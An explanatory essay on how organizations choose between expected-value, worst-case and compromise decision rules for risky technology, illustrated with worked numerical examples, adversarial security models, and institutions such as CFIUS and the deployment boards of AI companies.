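# How organizations decide between expected-value and worst-case reasoning about technology

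## Two ways to judge a risky technology, and who has to choose between them

Organizations that build, sell, fund or regulate powerful technology often have to decide whether something should go ahead when most of its uses are harmless but one might be disastrous. Companies usually defend a sale, an investment or a product release by its average result, arguing that most customers will use the technology well and that the gains exceed the harm done by the few who don't. Security officials ask what the most capable enemy could do with it. These arguments correspond to two rules in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and people who agree on every fact can reach opposite answers if they use different rules.

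### The two rules and where they part

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. Its expected value is $50 + $40 + $90, or $180. Decision theorists usually replace money with utility, a number for how much the person choosing values each outcome, and the rule is then to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

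Worst-case reasoning judges an option by the worst outcome it allows, however unlikely that outcome is. Decision theorists call the formal version maximin, which means choosing the option that has the best worst-case outcome. Because maximin doesn't use probabilities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the rules for complete ignorance, where the chooser has no information about the state of the world.

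Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a piece of software. Releasing it brings a benefit of 100 if all goes well and a loss of 5,000 if an attacker exploits it. Holding it back brings 0. If p is the chance of exploitation, the expected value of release is 100 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p, which simplifies to 100 − 5,100p. This is +49 at a 1% chance, so the company should release the software, but −53 at 3%, so it should not. The break-even chance is 100 divided by 5,100, about 1.96%, or odds of 50 to 1 against exploitation. At those odds, out of 51 such releases, on average 50 would gain 100 each and one would lose 5,000, for a total of zero.

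Under the worst-case rule, the company refuses to release the software whether the chance of exploitation is 3%, 1% or one in a million, even though at one in a million the expected value of releasing is almost the full 100. The worst result of releasing is −5,000 and the worst result of holding back is 0, so the rule favors holding back whenever exploitation is possible. This assumes that holding back is safe. If withholding the software could expose users to a loss of 6,000, the same rule would require release.

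Organizations seldom apply either rule strictly, but their language often shows which one they favor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the AI company's own models, states that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The report also discusses catastrophic harm in terms of likelihood, describing it as "likely to be mitigated". A strict worst-case reasoner would not be satisfied by this, because a catastrophe is still the worst possible outcome even if it is unlikely.

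### When nobody can settle the probability

In the software example, the decision depends on whether the probability is 1% or 3%, and experts may have no way to tell, because a new technology has no record of past failures to count. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes up the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can attach probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can only list the outcomes. Much of real life lies between the two, in what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, where analysts might know only that a probability is between 1% and 5%. Security officials sometimes know even less. According to *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World*, a newsletter essay from Designing Decisions, the CIA told US Vice President Dick Cheney in November 2001 that Pakistani nuclear scientists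 might have met Osama bin Laden. The warning implied a possible catastrophe but included very little that anyone could measure.

Knowing the lowest and highest estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision, even without probabilities. Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The probabilities aren't needed because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The same test works for the software release if the estimates run from 0.2% to 1.5%, all below the break-even chance, or from 3% to 10%, all above it. It doesn't work if they run from 1% to 3%, because the break-even chance falls within that range.

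Theorists have proposed rules for that situation, and the choice of rule matters as much as the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating each candidate probability as the view of one committee member. One rule, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the members' views. With views from 1% to 3%, the lowest expected value of release is −53, so the company refuses; with views from 0.5% to 1.5%, it is +23.5, so the company releases. This rule is less pessimistic than maximin because it uses the worst credible estimate but still weights the worst outcome by its probability. It also means that adding one pessimistic expert to the committee can decide the matter. A more permissive rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that at least one member ranks best. With views from 1% to 3%, it allows both release and refusal, so the company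 still has to choose between them.

So it matters who makes the estimate, because a product team and a security team can honestly arrive at figures on different sides of 1.96%. The burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, matters just as much. Suppose again that the evidence supports anything from 1% to 3%. If the objectors must show that the chance exceeds 1.96%, they fail and the release goes ahead. If the company must show that the chance is below 1.96%, it fails and the release stops, even though the evidence is the same.

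Institutions place this burden differently. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, may restrict a deal only on the basis of an analysis that includes, in its words, "credible evidence demonstrating the risk". The burden therefore falls on the government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, places the burden on developers of the most capable AI systems. It says a developer "should make a strong argument" that its system will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following it alone. Neither standard is numerical, and two reasonable officials could disagree about what counts as credible or strong. Someone must then make the final decision,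 and that person's attitude to risk can determine the outcome if the evidence does not settle it.

### Caution, risk aversion and precaution

Worst-case reasoning is easy to confuse with milder attitudes, such as ordinary caution. A cautious organization takes extra care, perhaps by running another test or adding an inexpensive safeguard, but it still weighs probabilities and costs. It doesn't need a special rule to justify paying $1 to remove a possible catastrophe.

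Risk aversion is a preference for less spread-out results, so a risk-averse person takes a sure sum over a gamble with the same average. A board that counts the loss of 5,000 as if it were 10,000 refuses the software release when the chance of that loss is 1% but approves it at 0.5%, whereas a worst-case reasoner refuses it at both.

The precautionary principle is a family of policy rules based on the idea that lack of proof of a harm does not justify failing to guard against it. The weakest versions require little more than caution, and the strongest come close to maximin. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* objects that a strong version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", since doing nothing is also dangerous.

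Scholars disagree about whether anyone should follow the worst-case rule. The philosopher John Rawls, whose argument Sunstein sets out, thought it plausible when three conditions hold together: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes possible under the other options. Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

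Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose by maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure uncertainty because it depends on probabilities that nobody has. He grants that it has force once people know that the chance of the worst case is within some low range. He doubts, however, that new technologies often meet Rawls's second condition, that little is lost by refusing. He argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He imagines a technology with a best case of $2 billion in annual net benefits and a worst case of a $10 million loss. Maximin would require banning it, which hardly anyone would want.

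Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) is blunter and calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though in that case an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits may support eliminating them anyway. He would have officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad ones, and what they give up by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. In the software example, the possible loss is fifty times the benefit, which makes refusal far easier to defend than in the $2 billion case. But that ratio does not justify refusal if the chance of the loss is known to be one in a million.

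### False alarms and missed threats

An organization that decides such cases can raise a false alarm, blocking something that would have been harmless, or miss a threat, allowing something that proves harmful. In the example, a false alarm forgoes a gain of 100 and a missed threat causes a loss of 5,000. With the same evidence, a stricter standard reduces missed threats but increases false alarms. An expected-value reasoner would accept up to fifty false alarms to prevent one missed threat.

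False alarms and missed threats harm different people. A false alarm hurts the seller, its investors and the customers who never get the product, but they can seldom prove that the product was harmless, because it never reached the market. After a missed threat, people can identify the victims, the date of the harm and usually who signed the approval.

Officials can face political backlash for approving a deal even if no harm results. CFIUS and President George W. Bush approved a bid for major US port operations by Dubai Ports World, a state-owned firm from the United Arab Emirates, but the firm abandoned it in 2006 after many in Congress said the deal would raise the risk of a terrorist attack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Happens When Foreign Investment Becomes a Security Risk?*, a law passed after the scandal gave Congress greater oversight of the committee. Complaints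 about false alarms tend to come from analysts and industry. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes one analyst, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who warns that limits on Chinese investment can be "imprecise (chilling more activity than intended)".

This division of losses can lead people who have never heard of maximin to act on the worst case. For an official who gets no credit for the benefit of 100 and all the blame for the loss of 5,000, the expected value of approval is −5,000p, which is negative at every probability above zero. A company that would bear only a tenth of the loss has its own break-even chance of 100 divided by 600, or about 16.7%. The two could agree that the chance of exploitation is 1% and still disagree about the release, and each could present a position that follows from its incentives as a principle about risk.

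Organizations can change sides, however. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company accepted a definite delay, which might prove unnecessary, to lower the chance of missing a real threat.

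### The institutions that hear both arguments

CFIUS consists of the heads of nine US departments and offices. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and according to CFIUS the other members come from Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State, Energy, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The committee therefore includes both economic and security departments. It assesses whether a particular foreign investment creates a national security risk that other laws do not adequately address.

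Applications to sell sensitive goods abroad, including "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, go first to the Department of Commerce. Under an executive order printed in the Federal Register (1995), the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each reviewing department makes its own recommendation to approve the application, deny it or return it without action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*.

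Corporate risk committees usually consist of company directors, or in some firms, senior executives. They judge whether the company's combined risks stay within what its board is willing to accept. They consider a dangerous product as one item among financial, legal and operational risks.

An AI deployment board is a group within an AI company that reviews evidence about risk and decides or advises on release. OpenAI's board is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, the group assesses whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and advises the chief executive or the chief executive's designee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge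 of the company's policy on catastrophic risk, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide on the deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic must also explain in the assessment whether the benefits justify the risks, a comparison that OpenAI's advisory group does not have to make.

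## Why an intelligent opponent changes the calculation

The software example treated the chance of exploitation as a fixed number that the company had to find out. That is reasonable for a storm or a worn-out valve, but not for a person. An adaptive adversary, an opponent who sees the defense and changes plans to suit it, can raise or lower the chance of harm after the company has made its decision. Security officials who distrust arguments based on averages usually rely on three premises: the chance of an attack depends on the defense, past attacks are a poor guide to the next one, and secret intelligence gives the defender only part of what the attacker knows. If all three hold, an expected value based on a fixed chance of attack can lead to the wrong decision.

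### A formula that works for floods

The calculation these officials object to has a standard form in US security agencies:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a given target. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack on it would succeed, and consequence is the loss if it did. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss for that target, and adding up the expected losses for all targets gives the total risk. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security used methods based on this formula to decide which infrastructure to protect first. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) considers the same three factors when it reviews foreign purchases of US businesses.

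The formula has a good record with natural disasters. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written by a committee of outside scientists, traces it to nineteenth-century forecasts of floods on the Thames. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage behind the levee. Analysts can estimate all three from river gauges, soil tests and property records, then compare their estimates with real floods. Even mature assessments are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, but the committee judged the department's natural-hazard models to be near the state of the art.

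It called the formula "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, where a choice that changes one of the three factors also changes the others. Norman Rasmussen, who directed a pioneering study of nuclear reactor accidents, had already warned in 1976 that such studies assume failures are random, and that this assumption is "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

### Two sites and one budget

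Suppose a defender has two sites and expects one attack. Site A has a threat of 0.8, a vulnerability of 0.5 and a consequence of 100. Site B has a threat of 0.2, the same vulnerability and a consequence of 150. Multiplying the three numbers gives a risk of 40 for A and 15 for B, or 55 in total. The defender can harden only one site, which cuts its vulnerability to 0.1. Hardening A lowers the total to 8 + 15 = 23, and hardening B lowers it only to 40 + 3 = 43, so the defender hardens A.

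Now suppose the attacker inspects the finished defenses and picks the target with the highest expected damage. If the defender has hardened A, the expected damage is 0.1 × 100 = 10 at A and 0.5 × 150 = 75 at B, so the attacker chooses B. If the defender has hardened B, the expected damage is 50 at A and 15 at B, so the attacker chooses A.

| Defender's choice | Expected loss by the formula | Expected loss if the attacker picks the best target |
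|---|---|---|
| Harden neither | 55 | 75 |
| Harden A | 23 | 75 |
| Harden B | 43 | 50 |

Money spent on A is wasted against this attacker, because B was already the better target. The defender doesn't have to be certain that the attacker will adapt to justify hardening B instead. Suppose the attacker adapts with probability q, and the original threat figures hold otherwise. Hardening A then leaves an expected loss of 23 + 52q and hardening B leaves 43 + 7q, so hardening B is the better choice once q exceeds about 44%.

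The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, recommends this kind of two-level calculation. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses the defense for which that response does the least damage. The arithmetic is the same as maximin, but the defender plans for the worst target more as a forecast than out of pessimism, because a competent attacker has a reason to choose it.

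A prediction of the attacker's choice is only as good as the defender's idea of what the attacker wants. Vicki Bier, who advised the 2010 review in its early phases, told the Center for Public Integrity that the department's assessments tend to assume an enemy who wants to maximize deaths or property damage, but that some terrorists might be happy with an attack that gets heavy media coverage. Suppose site A is a famous monument, and the attacker values success there at 200 and success at B at 100, while the defender's losses stay at 100 and 150. With neither site hardened, the attacker chooses A and the expected loss is 50. If the defender pays to harden A, the attacker switches to B and the expected loss rises to 75.

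### What past attacks and secret intelligence leave out

An attacker who learns of a risk estimate can make it false. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the middle one. The attacks the experts ranked as most likely now have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure which attack would succeed, might copy the experts' first choice, and then even a random ranking would come true.

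Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because accurate records can mislead too. In a data set Brown and Cox invented, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks did, so a defender would guard against type A. But elite attackers had carried out 1,000 of the 1,100 type A attacks and only 11 of the 1,011 type B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with type A and 91% with type B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with type A and 10% with type B. Type B works about twice as well for both groups, so a defender who blocks type A pushes attackers toward the more effective method.

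The US military research agency DARPA wanted its Integrated Crisis Early Warning System to predict political crises with 80% accuracy. According to an evaluation quoted in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a naive model that mostly projected past events forward came close to this target. However, it missed every new outbreak of conflict, since it could predict only more of the same. Its overall score was high because most places stay as they are from one period to the next, but security officials mainly need warning of the exceptions.

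A National Research Council committee had raised the same concern in 2008, when it reviewed the department's computer model of bioterrorism. The model covered 28 biological agents, and experts supplied the probability of each choice a terrorist might make. The committee objected that these probabilities were based on past events, although terrorists look ahead for weaknesses. It wrote that the probability of an intelligent adversary's course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised the department to correct the model's faults before basing decisions on it.

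Secret intelligence fills some of the gaps. But the 2010 review found that the department had trouble getting regular access to terrorism experts and used whoever was available. Most of what its local intelligence centers gathered concerned ordinary crime. Even excellent intelligence may miss what an attacker will learn later, and Brown and Cox work out the possible consequences.

In their example, an attacker can strike one of two ports. Both sides believe that an attack on port A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on port B a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. An analyst who assumes that the attacker will choose the port with the better odds defends only B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether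 an attack on B would work, and will turn to A if it wouldn't, defending only B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while defending both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). If the attacker can't find this out, defending only B is better. The best defense therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which is not one of the three factors in the formula.

### The defense of the formula

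Ezell, Bennett and colleagues answered the 2008 review in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). They accept that terrorists adapt, and they introduce game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, as a further tool. But they still consider expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" (quoted in Brown and Cox). They argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a reactor. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack, and that toy examples don't prove the rival methods would work at national scale.

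Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misranks real targets, and neither side offered a record of how real defenses had performed under its method. The critics' alternative also requires guesses, but about the attacker's aims and abilities rather than the probability of attack. Those are often easier to investigate, because a defender can test whether an attack is feasible without knowing whether anyone intends it.

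The critics still use probability, and their port example compares expected numbers of lives. The 2008 committee, which had to consider newer ways of handling uncertainty such as fuzzy logic, concluded that probability theory "is suited to the task". An intelligent opponent changes which site to protect, but the amount worth spending still depends on how likely an attack is. The two-site example assumed that an attack was coming. If the chance of any attack is 1% a year, hardening B saves 1% of the difference between 75 and 50, or 0.25 a year, and the defender shouldn't pay more than that for it.

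Agencies that lose confidence in their threat estimates can drift toward worst-case reasoning without deciding to. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which distributes the department's preparedness grants, set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant because it lacked the staff to assess them all. In most of its allocation programs, it weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%. For some, it changed the weights to 10% and 90% so that its assumptions about terrorists would matter less. Population largely determined the consequence figure, and the 2010 review concluded that the agency was roughly using population as a stand-in for risk. In a separate program for chemical plants, the department appeared to rank sites almost entirely by possible casualties.

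### The case against judging by the worst outcome

Consequences are easier to rank than threats, but someone can always describe a worse attack, so a committee that judges by the worst case has no reason to stop adding to its list. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) complains that this method "substitutes imagination for thinking" and favors any fear that would make a good movie plot.

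Defenders of worst-case reasoning can answer that only feasible attacks should count. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic excludes other attacks in principle, and in practice the attacker's abilities set the limit. In the two-site example, the worst feasible outcome is a loss of 150 at B, even if someone can imagine a larger one. To avoid long lists of speculative attacks, the 2010 review recommended fixed thresholds for adding a new scenario, such as evidence that a group's intentions or abilities have changed. This is a good answer, but it relies on probability because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged how probable it is.

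Refusing a technology also has a worst case. In one of Schneier's examples, a nuclear plant could melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. The same kind of argument can be made about any proposal, and Schneier concludes that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite, much as a strong precautionary principle rules out both action and inaction. Sunstein adds in *Maximin* that some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit. He calls these "miracles", and a rule based only on the worst outcomes gives them no weight.

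A strict user of maximin can still decide by comparing the worst cases. If a meltdown would be worse than a shortage, the country does without the plant. People are paralyzed only when they treat every worst case as equally forbidden. But committees tend to examine the harm from acting far more closely than the harm from refusing. The philosopher Jon Elster defended maximin for nuclear power in 1983 on the assumption that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes, and Gardiner later made a similar case about genetically modified crops. Both assumed that society would lose little by refusing, and Sunstein now thinks that both examples "look badly out of date".

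Schneier's remaining complaint is that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" by directing attention away from what people know, such as terrorism's past death toll. According to figures in Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, terrorists would have to kill 35 times as many people in the United States and Canada before the annual risk of death reached 1 in 100,000, the level at which a risk conventionally starts to become unacceptable. But that record partly reflects existing defenses and the choices attackers have made so far, and it includes no nuclear or large biological attack. Past averages are especially poor guides if the distribution of harm has a fat tail, which Sunstein describes as one where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from the death count, but evidence about who has the skills, materials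 and motive for a larger attack should still be considered.

Schneier and his opponents are closer on the burden of proof than they seem. He objects to requiring a project's supporters to prove that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. But he also says that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it against the status quo. A company could meet that standard with evidence that the chance of disaster is low.

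The best-known attempt to govern by the worst case is the "one percent doctrine". The journalist Ron Suskind reported that after the November 2001 briefing on Pakistani nuclear scientists, Cheney held that if there was a 1% chance they were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Designing Decisions links the episode to maxmin expected utility, another name for Γ-maximin. The doctrine is cruder, because Γ-maximin multiplies a loss by its highest credible probability, whereas treating 1% as 100% gives the loss a hundred times its weight. In the software example, release at a 1% chance of exploitation is worth +49, but the company would count it as −5,000 under the doctrine.

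Whether that is foolish depends on how burdensome the response is. An urgent investigation of the scientists was a small burden compared with a nuclear explosion, and an expected-value reasoner would have ordered it too. The case meets one of Sunstein's conditions for eliminating a worst case, which is that the outcome is very improbable but bad enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify preventing it.

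War is a much more expensive response. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its supporters warned of what Saddam Hussein might do with nuclear weapons he might have. Schneier counters that it was just as easy to imagine an invasion bringing widespread violence to the Middle East. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and widespread violence did follow the invasion. The case counts against the doctrine, though less clearly than critics suggest. US intelligence agencies had stated in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so an official who trusted them would have put the probability far above 1%. Expected-value reasoning gives no protection against a bad estimate, but comparing the worst case of war with the worst case of waiting might have given some.

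### Rules between the average and the worst

Theorists have proposed several compromises, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no consensus method for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate with confidence. A committee therefore has to pick a rule, and each rule requires it to settle a different question.

Suppose a company can release a product to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, or withhold it. The results depend on whether a capable attacker is interested. The payoffs in the attacker column assume the attacker makes the best use of whatever the company allows, and p is the chance that such an attacker exists.

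| Option | No capable attacker | Capable attacker | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, α = 0.6 | Lowest expected value, p from 5% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −200 | 200 | −20 | 10 |
| Restrict | 60 | −50 | 50 | 16 | 27 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If p is 10%, the expected values are 70 for release, 49 for restriction and 0 for withholding, so the company releases if it maximizes expected value. It withholds if it uses maximin, because 0 is the best of the three worst results.

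Minimax regret uses the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances:

regret = best payoff available in that state − payoff of the chosen option

The committee finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which it is smallest. Withholding has a regret of 100 if there is no attacker (a false alarm), and release has a regret of 200 if there is one (a missed threat). Restriction never has a regret above 50, so the committee restricts. This method needs no probabilities, but the committee must put lost benefits and security losses on one scale. It must also fix the list of options in advance, because adding an option can change the choice even if the committee rejects that option. Suppose someone adds an expensive defense program that loses 100 if there is no attacker and gains 60 if there is one. The committee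 would reject it because its largest regret is 200. But the program raises the best available result against an attacker from 0 to 60, which raises restriction's largest regret to 110. Withholding's largest regret stays at 100, so the committee now withholds.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of an option's best and worst results:

score = α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff

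The weight α runs from 0, which is maximin, to 1, which is maximax, the rule of choosing whatever has the best possible outcome. In this example, the company withholds if α is below about 0.45, restricts if it is between about 0.45 and 0.79, and releases if it is higher. The decision therefore depends on α, which measures the committee's optimism and can't be determined from evidence about attackers. The members have to agree on α openly, preferably before they consider a particular product. Using the rule at least requires them to state how optimistic they are, which someone arguing from a single frightening scenario doesn't have to do.

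Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected value across the credible probabilities, makes more use of evidence. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it its best-known formal basis in 1989. If the credible range for p is 5% to 30%, the company restricts, because restriction has the highest lowest-case expected value, 27. It releases if the range is 5% to 10% and withholds if the range is 5% to 60%. The committee must therefore decide whose estimates are credible, and it will argue about the top of the range, because that figure determines the lowest expected value of any option that an attacker would make worse.

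Brown and Cox recommend the same approach for terrorism. They say the defender should list probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know, then choose the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. In their example of two ports, A and B, the attacker might be able to research neither port, only B, or both. Across these cases, the largest expected loss is 612,000 lives if the defender protects only A, 342,000 if the defender protects only B, and 144,000 if the defender splits the protection. The defender can therefore choose to split the protection without knowing which case is true.

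A committee can also keep expected value but put a limit on the chance of catastrophe:

choose the highest expected value among options where P(catastrophe) ≤ c

Suppose the company defines a catastrophe as a loss of 100 or more and sets the cap, c, at 5%. If p is 10%, release has the highest expected value but exceeds the cap, so the company restricts instead. Banks' value-at-risk limits are similar to this rule. The rule suits organizations that want ordinary cost-benefit reasoning most of the time, but the committee has to define catastrophe, choose the cap and decide whether the middle or the top of an estimated range must fall below it.

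Caps on the probability of catastrophe don't account for the size of a loss beyond the threshold, so a 4% chance of losing 20,000 passes while a 6% chance of losing 200 fails. Risks that are each within the cap can also add up to a large one. A committee that approves twenty independent projects, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, has a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe, so it needs a limit on the total risk as well as on each project.

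Restriction does well in the table because it removes three-quarters of the possible loss and keeps 60% of the benefit. If the safeguard were weaker and an attacker could still cause a loss of 150, the compromise rules would no longer agree. The company would withhold under minimax regret, the Hurwicz score and the 5% cap. It would release to everyone under Γ-maximin with a range of 5% to 30%, because the weak restriction gives up 40 of the benefit and prevents too little harm to make up for it. A committee that sees these results before choosing its rule can pick one that justifies the answer it already preferred.

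## Whether benefits may be weighed at all: investment review and the disclosure of software flaws

Most of the compromise rules weigh a product's benefits against its dangers. A government committee can use such a rule only if the law lets it count the benefits, and US law allows this for some committees but not others. CFIUS, the foreign-investment committee, may consider only whether a deal threatens national security. Federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to warn a software maker about a flaw they have found or keep it secret for spying, and officials must weigh the gains from secrecy against the dangers. Seven departments, including Treasury, Commerce and Defense, take part in both.

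### The legal test for foreign investment

CFIUS describes its review as "solely to determine the effects of the transactions on the national security" of the country. Even if a deal would save a factory or bring a thousand jobs to a town, the committee is not allowed to accept a security risk in exchange for those benefits.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-based analysis* (2020) requires credible evidence of a risk before the committee imposes conditions or refers a deal to the President. It adapts the three factors in the risk formula to foreign buyers. Threat is the buyer's intent and capability to harm national security, vulnerability is how much the nature of the American business exposes the country to that harm, and consequence is the effect that "could reasonably result" if the buyer exploited that vulnerability. The word "reasonably" excludes the movie plots that Schneier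 complains about. Officials don't have to put numbers on the factors or multiply them, so they can consider how a buyer would respond to a safeguard, which the formula leaves out.

The evidence must be credible, but it only has to show that a threat is possible. In January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo, a California photonics company, to sell a chip business because of concerns about Chinese control. According to Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm's Divestment of EMCORE Corporation's Digital Chips Business* (2026), CFIUS had found credible evidence that HieFo "might take action that threatens to impair the national security".

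Because the committee doesn't count benefits, it is like an official who gets all the blame for a product's harms but no credit for its benefits. If it went by expected value alone, it would block every deal that carried any risk, just as a worst-case reasoner would. The evidence requirement prevents this by making the committee ignore risks it can't support. A deal with a speculative risk can therefore pass even if it does little good, but a well-supported risk blocks a deal, however beneficial, unless a safeguard removes the risk.

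### One category of the risk matrix

In 2026, CFIUS published a matrix of the risks it looks for. Its eight categories are critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data security, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. For each category, the committee describes the threat, the vulnerability, the consequence and what a safeguard would have to achieve, but the matrix has no column for benefits.

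HieFo's purchase of EMCORE's chip business shows how the supply-assurance category works. The business made chips from indium phosphide, a semiconductor used in fiber-optic equipment. HieFo bought it in April 2024 for $2.92 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). HieFo notified CFIUS only after the committee's staff had investigated the completed deal. Mondaq's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* reports that the Treasury named two risks, one of which was that the chips might go to buyers outside the United States.

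When the concern is supply assurance, the threat is a buyer who intends and is able to limit supplies to the government or other sensitive customers, or whose actions could have that result. An owner who moves production abroad to save money could therefore count as a threat without hostile intent. The vulnerability is that the American business makes something needed for critical national security missions, and the consequence is that the government loses access to it or gets a worse product. A safeguard has to ensure continued supply or an orderly replacement. For example, the buyer might promise to keep supplying the product for a fixed period and to notify the government before making changes.

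CFIUS must also determine that the safeguard "resolves the national security concerns". A committee that could count benefits might accept some of the risk that remains after mitigation if the deal was valuable enough. CFIUS cannot weigh benefits against that risk, so it has to decide whether the remaining risk is still a national security concern. The other risk in the HieFo case was access to EMCORE's know-how, which a promise about future supplies would not protect.

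Excluding benefits changes a decision only when the benefits are large, so an expected-value reasoner could easily have reached the same decision here. If the business was worth about $3 million and losing the chips would cost the country $300 million, a 1% chance of losing them would cancel out that value.

### From review to the President

Parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. If officials need more time, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which they can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. CFIUS clears the deal if no concerns remain. It may refer the deal to the President if it can find no adequate safeguard, and it also refers deals on which its members cannot agree. These referrals are a form of escalation, which means moving a disputed case to a higher decision-maker.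 The President has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

Filing with CFIUS is mostly voluntary, but clearance generally protects a deal from being reopened. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Chinese group Suirui to undo its February 2020 purchase of Jupiter Systems, which supplies audiovisual equipment to military-related and critical infrastructure customers, according to Debevoise's *President Trump Uses CFIUS to Unwind 2020 Chinese Acquisition of Jupiter Systems* (2025). The Treasury said it was concerned that someone might compromise Jupiter's products, according to Paul, Weiss' *Executive Order Requires Chinese Owners to Divest From US Technology Company*.

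In 2025, CFIUS reviewed 207 notices and investigated 114 of them. It cleared 15 after the parties agreed to safeguards, and the President prohibited two deals. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that one was Jupiter. The other was evidently HieFo, since CFIUS counts a prohibition under the year of the notice, not the order. From 2016 to 2025, parties filed 2,263 notices and presidents made nine decisions, or about one for every 250 notices.

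### What withdrawals hide

Outright refusals look very rare in those figures, but parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices in 2025, 58 of them after an investigation had begun. In most cases, CFIUS had told the parties that their deal posed a national security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Parties filed again in 51 cases, 37 of them in 2025 and 14 in 2026.

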